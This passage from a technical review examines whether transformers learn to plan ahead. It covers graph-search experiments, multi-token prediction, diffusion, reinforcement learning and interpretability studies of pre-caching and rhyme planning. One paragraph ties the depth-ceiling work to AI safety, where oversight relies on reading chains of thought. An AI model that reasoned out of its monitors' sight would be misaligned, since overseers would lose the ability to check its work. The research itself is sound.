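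Mixed lengths and varied goals leave the Clever Hans shortcut fully available, but the models still learned the task. Frydenlund concludes that the shortcut doesn't have to be removed, but that the model needs training signals that break the search into smaller parts, and that the original task removes all of these signals. Why the model needs them is still an open question.

A further experiment casts doubt on whether choosing a branch is the hard part. Before writing the path, the model had to write the first and last node of every branch as pairs, which in the example would be 3 with 1 and 9 with 8. It learned to recognise which nodes came first and which came last, but in 76 of 80 runs it couldn't match them reliably. Matching them means following the links without writing down the nodes in between, and involves no choice of branch. Frydenlund therefore argues that the difficulty lies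 in reconstructing a branch, not in planning. That diagnosis seems right, but the task is still relevant to planning, because a model can't choose a step for its later consequences if it can't work out what they are.

### Mixing shallow and deep problems

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, show how much further a model can get with suitable training data. They used more varied graphs, in which branches could merge and links could lead into the start node. The model had to give only the next node on a path to the goal. They measured difficulty by lookahead, roughly the number of links the model must search to tell the right direction from the wrong ones.

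Random graphs were poor training material because most required a lookahead of only one or two, and a lookahead above six was extremely unlikely. A six-layer transformer trained on 883 million such examples did badly even at a lookahead of five. A balanced training set made every lookahead from 1 to 20 equally common and included extra nodes and links so that simple rules of thumb would not work. Trained on this set, the same transformer learned to find paths almost perfectly at every lookahead.

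They also found that the successful model stored, at each node's position, a set of other nodes reachable from it. Each layer then merged these sets, so the distance covered could double from one layer to the next, much like the doubling method that Sanford and colleagues analysed. However, the model often merged smaller sets than it could have. It had more layers than it needed for the training graphs, so training did not push it to use them efficiently. This would explain why a model trained on lookaheads up to 12 managed 13 and 14 but nothing longer.

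Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, found that training examples can also be too hard. They studied a simplified transformer that decides whether two nodes are connected, and proved that L layers are enough for graphs with a diameter (the greatest distance between any two connected nodes) of up to 3ᴸ. Two layers can therefore handle a diameter of 9, and three layers can handle 27. Training graphs within this limit push the model towards the correct algorithm, while graphs beyond it push the model towards a crude rule based on how many links each node has. When the researchers kept the training graphs within the limit, both the simplified model and a standard transformer learned the exact algorithm.

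Even with balanced training data, the share of models that learned the task fell almost to zero as graphs grew. Saparov and colleagues found this with eight-layer models, using 14 random initializations for each graph size and 236 million examples. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, larger models found a partial solution faster, but model size had no clear relationship to the amount of training needed to find the complete one.

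Unlike GPT, the most successful of these models had no mask, so every position could use information from the whole graph, including links later in the list. The researchers repeated the size experiments with masked, left-to-right models and saw the same difficulty with larger graphs. But the near-perfect result at a lookahead of 20 came from an unmasked model, so it is better evidence about what solutions training can find than about left-to-right transformers.

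### How deep a search models discover for themselves

All of these successes relied on easier problems alongside harder ones. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) asked in *The Depth Ceiling* what models can discover without the easier problems. Their interest came from AI safety, where some researchers hope to monitor models by reading their chains of thought. This works better if models can't do much complicated reasoning without writing it down.

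They used path-star graphs and asked for only the first step, so the model had no later tokens on which to learn a shortcut. Each model trained on graphs with a single depth (the number of links from start to goal) and a single number of branches. To compare graphs with different numbers of branches, they converted accuracy into a skill score:

skill = (accuracy − 1/d) / (1 − 1/d).

Guessing gives a skill of 0 and perfect performance gives a skill of 1. With two branches, 75% accuracy gives a skill of 0.5. A model was credited with a given depth if it convincingly beat chance for at least one of five branch counts between 2 and 10.

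| Model | Training graphs per setting | Greatest depth learned |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, 1.6 million parameters | 100,000 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 10,000 | 3 |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion | 10,000 | 4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 2,000 | 4 |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion | 2,000 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 |

The small transformer, trained from scratch, could solve the worked example with start 7 and goal 8, which has a depth of 3. It performed perfectly at that depth with two to five branches. At depth 4 it did no better than guessing, and increasing its layers from 8 to 16 or 32 made no difference. Alibaba's Qwen models and OpenAI's GPT-4o, already pretrained on large amounts of text, did much better than the small transformer with ten branches, but none of them learned depth 6.

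Models first learned to name any neighbour of the start, which raised their accuracy to chance, 1/d. After that, accuracy either jumped abruptly to nearly 100% or stayed at chance while the small transformer memorised its training graphs. This all-or-nothing pattern would be expected if training gives no credit for a partly correct search.

Xu and colleagues couldn't train GPT-5.4, a newer OpenAI model, so they prompted it with its internal reasoning switched off. With no examples, it reached depth 5. With three solved examples that showed only the answers, it reached depth 7 and failed at 8. Even with the examples, it didn't master every depth it reached, and its average skill was 0.82 at depth 5 and 0.63 at depth 6.

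Models could carry out deeper searches than they could learn by training on them directly. After training only on graphs of depth 5, the best models did better than chance on graphs of up to depth 8, although models trained directly on depths 6, 7 or 8 learned nothing useful. When they made mistakes on the deeper graphs, they had often traced back from the goal but stopped early, so they picked a node on the correct branch that was too close to the goal. In the worked example, this would mean answering 4 instead of 9. Such mistakes made up 95% of all errors for Qwen 2.5 7B.

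The limit for the larger models is less certain than it looks in the table, because they had far fewer training graphs than the small model. GPT-4o had only 100. Xu and colleagues say more data might raise the limit, but they think this is unlikely because performance drops so suddenly from one depth to the next. The difference in training data also means we can't tell from the table precisely how much a larger model helps.

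### Writing the search down

As a control, Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the backward search before answering. In the worked example, the model would write 8, 4, 9, and the last node would be its answer. All four Qwen models learned this within about 20 training updates and were nearly perfect on graphs of depth 20, the deepest tested. The small transformer solved graphs of depth 20 with up to five branches but failed with ten.

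The written search is the same sequence that Bachmann and Nagarajan used in their reversed control, except for the start node at the end. Its success fits the theory, since once a node is written, the next step takes only one lookup. It doesn't show that the models would have learned the method on their own, because every training example demonstrated it.

Another of Frydenlund's experiments suggests that models might not find a useful order for written steps on their own. The models had to list the nodes of the correct branch, in any order, before giving the path. Listing them backwards from the goal would have made every step easy, but the models didn't find that order, and on longer branches they often failed to list the right nodes at all. Written steps made the task trivial only when the training data specified the backward order.

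Saparov and colleagues also found limits to written search. They trained models to write out a depth-first search, following one route to a dead end and then going back to try another. Three layers were enough for every graph size they tested, but learning became harder as the graphs grew, and larger models needed more total computation to learn the search. The next step in a depth-first search depends on which nodes the model has already visited and which still have unexplored links. Tracing back from the goal on a path-star graph requires no such record. How much writing helps seems to depend on how easy each written step is, and a search with many dead ends still requires a good deal of computation in each forward pass.

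Xu and colleagues also tried to train the small transformer to do the written steps internally. They first trained it on the full backward search, then removed the written nodes one at a time, starting with those nearest the goal, until only the answer was left. With two branches, it learned to solve graphs of depth 6 in a single forward pass, twice the depth it had discovered without this help. So the network had the capacity for a deeper search than it had discovered, at least on such simple graphs. With three or more branches, this method got no further than depth 3.

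### How the results fit together

The experiments look more contradictory than they are, partly because the papers count path length differently. Bachmann and Nagarajan include the start node, so the shallowest graphs they tested, with a path length of 5, have a depth of 4 by Xu and colleagues' count. Xu and colleagues' small transformer begins to fail at depth 4, which is also where Frydenlund's unmodified task begins. Xu and colleagues present their success at depth 3 as contrary to the complete failure in the earlier work, but Bachmann and Nagarajan never tested graphs that shallow and had said that short paths might be learnable.

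In all the failing setups, every problem is equally deep and the model gets credit only for completing the whole search. The number of layers can't explain the failures at depth 4, because eight layers should be enough to follow more than a hundred links by Sanford and colleagues' formula. Writing from left to right isn't the cause either, since the same kind of model succeeds when the path is reversed or when the training data includes easier cases.

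Teacher forcing contributes to the lack of training signal when the answer contains the full path, because the shortcut makes the later tokens uninformative. But the signal can also be too weak without that shortcut. Xu and colleagues still found a ceiling when they removed the later steps from the answer, as Bachmann and Nagarajan had when they trained on the first step alone. Rewarding the correct first step would provide no more information than training on that step if the model had to answer without writing anything down. Next-token training can teach lookahead if the data contains a usable range of shallower problems, but it does so unreliably on large graphs.

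Nobody has fully explained the effect of graph size. Saparov and colleagues gave their models a balanced range of problems and hundreds of millions of examples, but training still rarely succeeded on the largest graphs. A lack of easier problems can't explain those failures. The researchers suggest that other training methods or architectures might help, and they don't rule out that much larger models would behave differently.

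### What toy graphs leave open

A path-star graph removes almost everything that makes ordinary text predictable. Its nodes are arbitrary numbers, its branches are identical in shape, and a model that has worked out half of a branch can still only guess the next step. Xu and colleagues regard this as the cleanest and easiest case, so failure here would be a bad sign for harder problems. The task does take little computation, but it may be unusually hard to learn. In a proof or a computer program, a half-finished plan often makes the next step easier to predict, and a model can learn from that partial success. Xu and colleagues accept that such clues could get around part of the bottleneck.

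Pretraining data is also more varied than a set of graphs with one fixed depth. It contains short and long arguments, worked solutions, and texts that state their conclusion first. This variety resembles the changes that made Frydenlund's task learnable, but no one has shown that it has the same effect. Pretraining may partly explain why LLaMA 7B mastered the lookahead task in *Beyond Autoregression*, but GPT-2 Large was also pretrained and failed on path-star graphs of depth 4.

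Frydenlund advises against using graph search as a stand-in for planning in natural language, since models' difficulties with it may come from details of the setup. In one case, the number of successful runs fell from 16 to 3 out of 20 after a return to the original setup, which had a fixed training set, 100 possible node numbers and the question placed after the graph. Results that depend this much on the setup can't give a general figure for how many steps ahead a language model can plan.

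The tests also prevent models from writing out their reasoning, which deployed models normally do. GPT-5.4's limit of seven links applies to one forward pass with reasoning switched off, on a task made of meaningless numbers. On familiar material, a model might do better in a single pass because it has learned which steps tend to follow which, or it might only appear to plan because it has seen similar solutions. Accuracy on toy graphs can't distinguish between these possibilities. Doing so requires examining what a pretrained model represents while it writes ordinary text.

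## Experiments that change the training objective

If next-token training stops models from learning to look ahead, a different training objective should help even when the task and the network stay the same. The "teacherless" training described in the previous section was an early test of this and had mixed results. Researchers have since tried several other changes, but some also alter how the model generates its answer, which makes it harder to tell what helped.

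| Method | What changes in training | What changes in generation |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-token prediction | The model predicts several future tokens at each position | Nothing |
| Rearranged data | Some examples show a later part of the answer early | Nothing, or the model writes a later step first |
| Latent lookahead | The model predicts several future tokens in extra internal steps | The model runs extra forward passes before it writes a token |
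| Discrete diffusion | The model fills in hidden tokens from those on both sides | The model fills in the answer in any order, over several passes |
| Outcome-based reinforcement learning | A score for the whole answer replaces the correct next token | Nothing |

### Multi-token prediction

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, used a transformer with one shared stack of layers and k output heads. A head is a small final layer that turns the activations at a position into a prediction. Head 1 predicts the next token, head 2 the one after it, and so on. The loss at position t is the average over the heads:

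loss = −(1/k) × [log p₁(xₜ₊₁ | x₁…xₜ) + log p₂(xₜ₊₂ | x₁…xₜ) + … + log pₖ(xₜ₊ₖ | x₁…xₜ)],

where pₘ is the probability that head m gives to the correct token. With k = 1, this is ordinary next-token training. The method still uses teacher forcing, because the model sees the correct tokens up to xₜ, but head 2 has to predict xₜ₊₂ without seeing xₜ₊₁. After training, the model generates with head 1 alone, one token at a time. This makes multi-token prediction a fairly clean test of the training objective.

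In the previous section's graph, the start is 7, the goal is 8 and the answer is 7, 9, 4, 8. After 7, head 1 has to predict 9 and head 2 has to predict 4. Head 2 can't use the Clever Hans shortcut, because the answer so far doesn't include 9, but it can find 4 by going back one link from 8. After 9, head 2 has to predict 8, which it can copy from the question. The model is therefore trained to copy the goal, go back one link and go back two. Frydenlund provided a similar range of easier searches by varying the goal, without changing the objective.

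Huang and colleagues compared next-token and multi-token training on graphs with two branches of four links each. With 500,000 training examples, a 16-million-parameter model trained to predict just two tokens at each position reached 100% accuracy. With next-token training, the model stayed at 50%, the accuracy of guessing, however much data it had.

They also tested binary trees, in which the path branches at every node, so the previous node never determines the next one. Next-token training improved with more data and larger models, but multi-token prediction still did better in most settings, especially when data or model size was limited. They conclude that removing the shortcut can't be the only way multi-token prediction helps. The comparison is less informative for large models. The number of such puzzles is finite, and Huang and colleagues warn that a large enough model might memorise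 them all.

Two further tasks were less artificial. In Countdown, the model combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. In 3-SAT, it assigns true or false to seven variables to satisfy all 45 conditions, each involving three variables. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

| Tokens predicted at each position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
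| Countdown | 60.3 | 60.4 | 63.2 | 62.1 | 62.8 | 63.2 | 64.9 |
| 3-SAT | 10.4 | 28.2 | 69.5 | 63.1 | 82.8 | 82.0 | 87.5 |

The improvement was large on 3-SAT and small on Countdown. Part of the 3-SAT difference may be due to overfitting, because the model trained on the same 50,000 formulas 300 times. Huang and colleagues report accuracy at the end of training for 3-SAT, but the best accuracy at any point in training for Countdown.

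### How the model learns to work backwards

Huang and colleagues also analysed a very small case mathematically. Suppose a graph has the links 3→7, 6→0, 7→2 and 3→6, with goal 0 and start 3. The correct path is 3, 6, 0, and the hard token is the 6. The model receives the sequence

3 7 6 0 7 2 3 6 0 3,

in which the last two tokens are the goal and the start. A two-layer transformer can find the 6 as follows:

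1. In the first layer, positions copy the token just before them. The last position, which holds the start, picks up the goal, 0. The position where 0 appears in the list of links picks up the 6.
2. In the second layer, the last position looks for the goal in the list and reads what the first layer stored there, which is the 6.

The same network can represent this solution under either objective. With two-token prediction, head 2 has to predict the goal, which always comes just before the last position. In the simplified model, head 2 reads directly from the first layer, so its errors train that layer to look one position back. The second layer then only has to learn to match the goal with its place in the list.

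With next-token training, corrections reach the first layer only through the second, which gives equal weight to every position at the start of training. The right answer, 6, is somewhere in the list of links but never just before the last position, because the goal occupies that spot. Huang and colleagues prove that the initial corrections therefore push the first layer away from looking one position back, even though the solution requires it to do so.

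The proof relies on a restricted form of attention, branches with only two links, and a question that puts the goal right before the start. However, a standard eight-layer transformer behaved similarly on graphs with five branches of four links each. With next-token training, it scored 97% on the training graphs but 20% on new ones, which is no better than guessing. Its late layers attended mostly to the start node. When trained to predict three tokens at a time, it scored 100% on both and attended mostly to the goal. These attention patterns fit a backward search, though they are only indirect evidence of how the model finds the path.

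### Joining up known routes

A model may also have to combine routes it has only seen separately. For instance, it might have trained on paths from A to B and from B to C, but none from A to C. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction*, using one-layer transformers on random graphs of 100 nodes. Unlike in the path-star task, each model worked with a single fixed graph that never appeared in the prompt, so the model had to learn the links from training paths and store them in its weights.

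The researchers grouped test questions by how many steps the model had to take from the start to reach a node from which the training data showed a path to the target. The "separate heads" design is the one Huang and colleagues used. The "enhanced" version adds a six-layer network that predicts the second token and receives the correct next token during training. All the models generated their answers one token at a time. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

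| Steps before a known route | Next-token | Two-token, separate heads | Two-token, enhanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.6 | 92.0 | 94.6 |
| 1 | 86.6 | 85.5 | 90.1 |
| 2 | 63.8 | 66.4 | 72.6 |
| 3 or more | 30.8 | 36.1 | 43.8 |

Two-token prediction helped most on the hardest questions. In the analysis by Zhong and colleagues, the extra predictor learns which nodes are linked. If the model has already learned that B leads to C and C leads to the target, an error in predicting C two steps ahead also trains it to treat B as a good way to reach the target. The same process can train the model on some links that don't exist, but they found this did little harm.

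The gains weren't reliable. On graphs with 300 nodes, two-token prediction with a simple added layer lowered accuracy on the two-step questions from 56.2% to 50.1%, although it raised accuracy slightly when the model used larger vectors to represent the nodes. The separate-heads version also did worse than next-token training on Blocksworld, a planning problem about stacking blocks, at every amount of training data tested. With the most data, it scored 76.3%, compared with 77.9% for next-token training and 85.7% for the enhanced version.

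Giving the extra predictor the correct next token helps here because the links are not in the prompt, so learning to look one up from the previous node is useful in itself. On a path-star graph, it would bring back the Clever Hans shortcut. The two studies therefore test different skills, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other.

### Putting part of the future first

Rearranging the training data can also give a model information about later tokens, without changing the network or the loss on each token. In *Looking beyond the next token*, Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) copied a later part of the answer to an earlier point and enclosed the copy in special markers. For the example graph, a training answer might read 7, [4], 9, 4, 8, with brackets standing for the markers. To write the 4, the model has to go back one link from the goal, and it can then find 9 by going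 back one more. They rearranged half of the training examples this way and left the rest in their normal order.

They further trained Meta's pretrained Llama 3.2 on 200,000 graphs of each shape. They tested it both in the usual way and with an opening marker that prompted it to write a later part of the path first. The table shows the share of paths that the one-billion-parameter version got right.

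| Branches | Links from start to goal | Next-token data | Rearranged data, usual generation | Rearranged data, later part first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 4 | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 4 | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 9 | 50% | 50% | 91% |

On the shorter graphs, the model wrote the correct path from left to right without help during generation. Training on the easier order had taught it to do the search in its activations. On the longest graph, it still needed to write a later part of the path first. This resembles the reversed control in the previous section because in both cases the model can work back from the goal in smaller steps.

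After training on rearranged data, the three-billion-parameter version solved even the longest graph in the usual way. More surprisingly, it solved the four-link graphs with two and five branches perfectly after ordinary next-token training, although it still did no better than guessing with 20 branches or with nine links. Thankaraj and colleagues don't separate the effects of size and pretraining, but their results show that a model can learn this kind of lookahead through next-token training, even without easier examples in the task data.

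Another task involved several hard choices. The model had to execute an algorithm that finds groups of nodes that can all reach one another. On graphs with 15 nodes, accuracy was 27% after next-token training. After training with a random later step inserted, it was 48% with usual generation and 51% when the model first wrote a later step of its own choosing, so most of the benefit again came from training.

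### Looking ahead in activations

Noci and colleagues proposed latent lookahead, which changes both training and generation. Before writing certain tokens, the model feeds its final activations back in as an extra input, runs again, and repeats this for a fixed number of steps. During training, each step has to predict one of the upcoming tokens. The steps can all exchange information, so later ones can help correct earlier ones. After the last step, the model uses the first one to write the next token.

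In the 4×4 Sudoku example, the model could use the internal step for the second blank to work out that its digit is 3. That would help the model choose 1 for the first blank without writing anything down beforehand.

Noci and colleagues trained two-layer transformers from scratch on four tasks and compared them with ordinary next-token models. They also trained models with "pause" tokens, which give the model extra positions for computation without requiring it to predict the future there. In ProsQA, the model must identify which of two candidate nodes can be reached from a given start. The table gives accuracy in percent.

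| Task | Next-token | Pause tokens | Latent lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 Sudoku | 78.0 | 86.0 | 93.5 |
| 9×9 Sudoku | 12.5 | 12.5 | 35.5 |
| ProsQA | 80.5 | 82.5 | 91.8 |
| 7×7 mazes | 18.5 | 19.5 | 21.5 |

The maze result is weak because the test set had only 200 mazes, and the difference from next-token training amounts to six of them. The Sudoku results are more convincing. Extra layers alone did not produce the same benefit. On the small Sudoku, the two-layer model reached 89% with 15 internal steps, while an ordinary 32-layer transformer using about as much computation reached 80%.

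Another control kept the internal steps but dropped the requirement that they predict future tokens. It did better than next-token training but worse than the full method, so both the extra computation and the training signal seem to matter. Ordinary multi-token prediction also helped on the Sudoku puzzles, but the gain levelled off as the number of predicted tokens grew, while accuracy with latent lookahead kept rising.

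### Diffusion

Discrete diffusion models can fill in tokens in any order instead of generating them left to right. During training, the model learns to predict randomly hidden tokens from the visible tokens on both sides. To generate an answer, it starts with every token hidden and fills them in over several passes, beginning with its highest-confidence predictions. In the Sudoku example, it could write the 3 in the second blank before filling in the first.

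Ye and colleagues trained a diffusion model on the shuffled-links task that their small autoregressive models had failed, using the same 50,000 examples. Its accuracy was perfect at every distance. They argue that diffusion makes hard tokens easier to learn because the model practises predicting each one with different parts of the answer visible. The prediction is easy when most of the answer is visible and gets harder as more tokens are hidden.

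They also compared the two approaches on larger puzzles. On Countdown with four numbers, a diffusion model with 85 million parameters solved 91.5% of the puzzles, and an autoregressive model of the same size solved 45.8%. With five numbers, the scores fell to 46.6% and 5.1%. On 9×9 Sudoku, a diffusion model with 6 million parameters solved every test puzzle, while its autoregressive counterpart solved 20.7%. LLaMA with 13 billion parameters solved 32.9% after further training on the puzzles.

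The autoregressive model's mistakes on Countdown show what a lack of lookahead can look like. Given the numbers 16, 4, 40 and 51 and the target 87, it wrote

51 − 40 = 11, 16 × 4 = 64, 11 + 64 = 87.

The first two equations are correct, but they leave no way to reach 87, so the model wrote a false sum at the end. A correct solution is 16 / 4 = 4, 40 + 51 = 91, 91 − 4 = 87. In the four-number problems, the model made arithmetic errors in 0.2% of first, 7.2% of second and 48.9% of third equations. The false sums mostly resulted from poor earlier choices, which the model couldn't undo.

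The diffusion model has two advantages here, a different training objective and the ability to write in a flexible order. It still solved 75% of the four-number problems when it had to fill in the whole answer in a single pass, so flexible ordering over several passes accounts for only part of its lead. But the single-pass model also generates text differently from an autoregressive one, so this result doesn't isolate the training objective as cleanly as multi-token prediction does.

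A later study, *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry* (2026), also used star-shaped graphs. It reports that non-autoregressive models need fewer layers and exponentially fewer training examples than autoregressive ones. The autoregressive models often failed unless the researchers adjusted the range or order of training problems, which agrees with the earlier results on mixing shallow and deep graphs.

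### From puzzles to language models

All the large gains so far come from models trained on a single kind of puzzle. The evidence of gains in models that handle ordinary text is much weaker.

Noci and colleagues tried adding latent lookahead to two pretrained models. On three sets of reasoning questions, it changed the accuracy of OLMo 2 (one billion parameters) by between −1.0 and +2.8 percentage points, depending on the questions and the number of internal steps. For Qwen 2.5 (half a billion parameters), accuracy improved by at most 0.7 points on school mathematics problems and did not improve on Sudoku. The researchers ran each training set-up only once, so differences this small could be due to chance.

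They suggest that pretrained models may have already learned some lookahead, which would leave less to gain. That may be true for mathematics, but it doesn't explain the Sudoku result, because Qwen's accuracy there was low to begin with. Their other explanation, that the skill is hard to add late in training, seems more likely. Testing it would require pretraining a language model with latent lookahead from the start, which they leave to future work.

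Thankaraj and colleagues tested training on rearranged data using short children's stories. When they told their model how a later sentence should read, GPT-4, as judge, preferred its stories to those of a next-token model prompted with examples 77% of the time. This shows that the model can write towards a goal, but the user supplied that goal. When both models wrote without one, GPT-4 preferred the stories from the model trained on rearranged data only 40% of the time (confidence interval 36% to 45%), which suggests that the training, if anything, made ordinary storytelling slightly worse.

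Developers already use multi-token prediction in large models. Huang and colleagues list DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-Next, Nemotron 3 and MiMo-V2-Flash as examples, and cite earlier work in which it improved results in mathematics and programming. But it can also speed up generation, and developers may use it for that reason, so its popularity isn't evidence that it improves planning. The better results don't establish this either, since a model can improve at mathematics and programming in many ways that don't involve lookahead.

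### Rewarding whole answers

Outcome-based reinforcement learning has had a much larger effect on language models, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's gains in competition mathematics showed.

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, examined how this works on a simple path-finding problem. As in the study by Zhong and colleagues, a one-layer transformer had to learn a fixed graph of 100 nodes from example paths. They first trained it to predict the next token in randomly chosen correct paths, then used reinforcement learning on the same pairs of start and target nodes.

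If the model's prediction depends only on the target and the current node, which was roughly true in their experiments, the best it can do under next-token training is to reproduce the frequencies in the data:

P(next node is k | target i, current node j) = N(i, j, k) / N(i, j).

Here N(i, j) is the number of times the training paths passed through j on the way to i, and N(i, j, k) is the number of times they then went to k. If N(i, j) is zero, training doesn't determine which node the model should choose after j, even if the model could work out a route from other paths. More training on the same data doesn't help, and in the experiment it steadily lowered accuracy on new pairs.

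In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, called policy gradient, the model generates paths and training makes the correct ones more likely. Wang and colleagues prove that if a correct path earns a reward of 1 and any other path earns 0, policy gradient is the same as next-token training on the model's own correct paths. The advantage comes from exploration, because the model sometimes finds correct paths that weren't in the original data and learns from them as well. Accuracy on new pairs rose at first.

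With this method, however, the model gradually settled on a single path for each pair. It kept losing variety even after it had become perfect on the training pairs, and its accuracy on new pairs then fell. A penalty for moving too far from the original model preserved more variety in the paths but limited how accurate the model could become.

They compared this with Q-learning, in which the model learns to estimate how much future reward each possible next step will bring. With a reward only for a complete correct path, Q-learning failed almost completely. It worked when the model earned 1 for reaching the target and lost 1 for any move along a link that doesn't exist. The score of each possible next node k, other than the target itself, then settles at

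score(k) = A + R − 1,

where A is 1 if the current node links to k, and R is 1 if the target can be reached from k. Only nodes that meet both conditions score 1, and they all score the same, so the model keeps its variety. It did better on new pairs than policy gradient did. In this case, what helped was feedback on individual steps, and a reward for the outcome alone was not enough.

These results come from a tiny model that had to answer without writing out any reasoning first, so they can't directly explain the success of DeepSeek-R1-Zero. They do suggest a limit of policy gradient, which can only reinforce what the model already does some of the time. On path-star graphs, rewarding a lucky first guess would teach the model nothing beyond what it learns from ordinary training on the correct first step.

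A model that writes a chain of thought can explore more because it can try different ways of breaking up the problem, and training will reinforce any that make the right answer more likely. It might discover a backward search this way without seeing one demonstrated, provided it sometimes writes one by chance. This would improve the model's written planning, but it wouldn't show that the model can look any further ahead in a single forward pass.

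## Measurements of planning inside trained models

Researchers have searched the activations of models trained on ordinary text for signs of preparation for later words, and their results seem to conflict. Some models appear to select a rhyme before generating the first word of the line, while in others the activations show no sign of a problem's answer until the last step of the written reasoning.

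### How next-token training can prepare for later tokens

Because later positions read earlier activations, next-token training adjusts the computation at position i to reduce the loss at later positions as well as its own loss, Lᵢ. The correction has two parts:

correction at i = ∂Lᵢ/∂θᵢ + Σ ∂Lⱼ/∂θᵢ, over all positions j after i.

Here θᵢ stands for the model's weights as it uses them at position i. The first part improves the prediction of the next token, and the sum improves later predictions.

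Wu and colleagues distinguish two ways activations could come to hold information about later tokens. In pre-caching, the model computes something that doesn't help with the next token but will be useful later. For example, it might retrieve "Austin" as early as the word "Texas" in "The capital of Texas is Austin." In the breadcrumbs explanation, the information that helps most with the next token also happens to help with later ones. For example, a model in the middle of a story about a cat has to represent the cat to predict the next word, and the same information remains useful for many words afterwards.

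"Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?" used "myopic" training to measure pre-caching, in which a model computes information at one position that helps it predict later tokens. During this training, later positions could still read earlier activations, but errors at later positions no longer changed how the model computed those activations. If the loss is higher than under ordinary training, the difference shows how much the model normally gains from pre-caching.

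They first tested for pre-caching on an artificial task that requires it. Each position has a random number x and a switch. The model must output x if the switch is off, and the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten positions if it is on. A two-layer transformer can do this if every position computes its own sine in the first layer, even though it doesn't need that sine for its own output, and later positions add up ten of them in the second layer. Without pre-caching, the second layer would have to compute all ten sines at once. The table shows the loss, scaled so that a model that always outputs zero has a loss of 1.26.

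| Chance that the switch is on | Normal training | Later corrections blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 10% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 30% | 0.003 | 1.03 |
| 100% | 0.007 | 1.26 |

The switch was on 1% of the time, so about 90% of the sines were never needed (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90), but the model still learned to compute them under normal training.

On ordinary text, pre-caching mattered much less. Wu and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 from scratch on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens. The loss was 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with later corrections blocked, which means the normally trained model typically gave the correct token about 13% more probability. A model that couldn't use earlier positions at all had a loss of 5.33, so the blocked model kept about 94% of the benefit of context. At this size, breadcrumbs account for most of what later positions gain from earlier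 ones.

In another check, the researchers trained a network purely to predict the next token, using the normally trained model's activations for earlier tokens. Its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the normal model's. If the normal model had been giving up much accuracy on the next token to prepare for later ones, the improvement should have been larger.

In Pythia, a family of open language models, the gap between normal and blocked training grew with size across models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. This trend suggests that larger models pre-cache more. The size of the gap isn't comparable with GPT-2's, because the Pythia models had already been pretrained normally. The 64-token passages also leave little room for long-range preparation.

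### Pre-caching is not the same as planning

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found a much larger gap when they trained tiny models on simple children's stories. Blocking later corrections raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29. The blocked models still represented parts of speech and other grammatical features about as well as the normal ones. Pre-caching contributed more to a feature that tracked a passage's position in the story.

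Another of their tasks shows why a loss gap doesn't measure how much a model plans. The model had to work out which tokens most often followed the token "A" in a random sequence. A two-layer transformer can do this if its first layer records, at each position, whether the previous token was "A". That record doesn't help predict the next random token, so it counts as pre-caching, and models with later corrections blocked couldn't learn the task. But recording the previous token isn't planning, because it involves no choice made for the sake of a later one.

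Rofin and colleagues also describe a third way for such features to arise, which they call circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a calculation it learns because it is useful in one place will also run in places where it isn't. This helps explain what a transformer learns from transcripts of the board game Othello. Probes, small models trained to read information out of another model's activations, can recover the state of the board, but they do better on squares that affect which moves are legal next. Pre-caching and circuit sharing gave the model some training signal on the other squares, but only the relevant squares also got a signal from predicting the next move. Next-token training therefore favoured information with an immediate use but didn't exclude the rest.

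Their most direct evidence for breadcrumbs comes from Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google with about two billion parameters. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into a large number of features, ideally with one concept each. They switched off one feature at a time and compared the effects:

Q = change in all later predictions / change in the next prediction.

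A high Q suggests pre-caching. Rofin and colleagues also trained linear maps on the activations at a single position to predict tokens up to five places further ahead. At every distance, the maps relied more on features with a low Q, whereas they should have relied on features with a high Q if pre-caching made later tokens predictable. Rofin and colleagues conclude that the ability to predict several tokens ahead comes from similarities between what different positions need, not from implicit planning.

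That conclusion fits the average token in ordinary text, but a model could still prepare for a particular word in cases too rare to affect the average much. The features with a high Q were often related to code and other formal text, which suggests that pre-caching is concentrated in certain kinds of writing. Poetry is another place to look, because a rhyme has to fit both the line before it and the words that lead up to it.

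### Rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected it to improvise, writing most of the line and only then choosing a word that rhymed and made sense.

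The researchers examined the model through an approximate copy whose internal parts, called features, are easier to interpret. They could trace which of the copy's 30 million features influenced each other and the output. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, they found features for both "rabbit" and "habit". Features for the sound of "grab it" had activated these, and they in turn made "rabbit" more likely at the end of the second line.

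Tracing connections in a copy only produces a hypothesis about the real model, so the researchers then used steering, which adds a vector to the activations to test whether what the activations encode causes later output. They suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" in Claude itself and added a feature for "green" found in another poem. This changed the probability of the final word only when they intervened at the line break.

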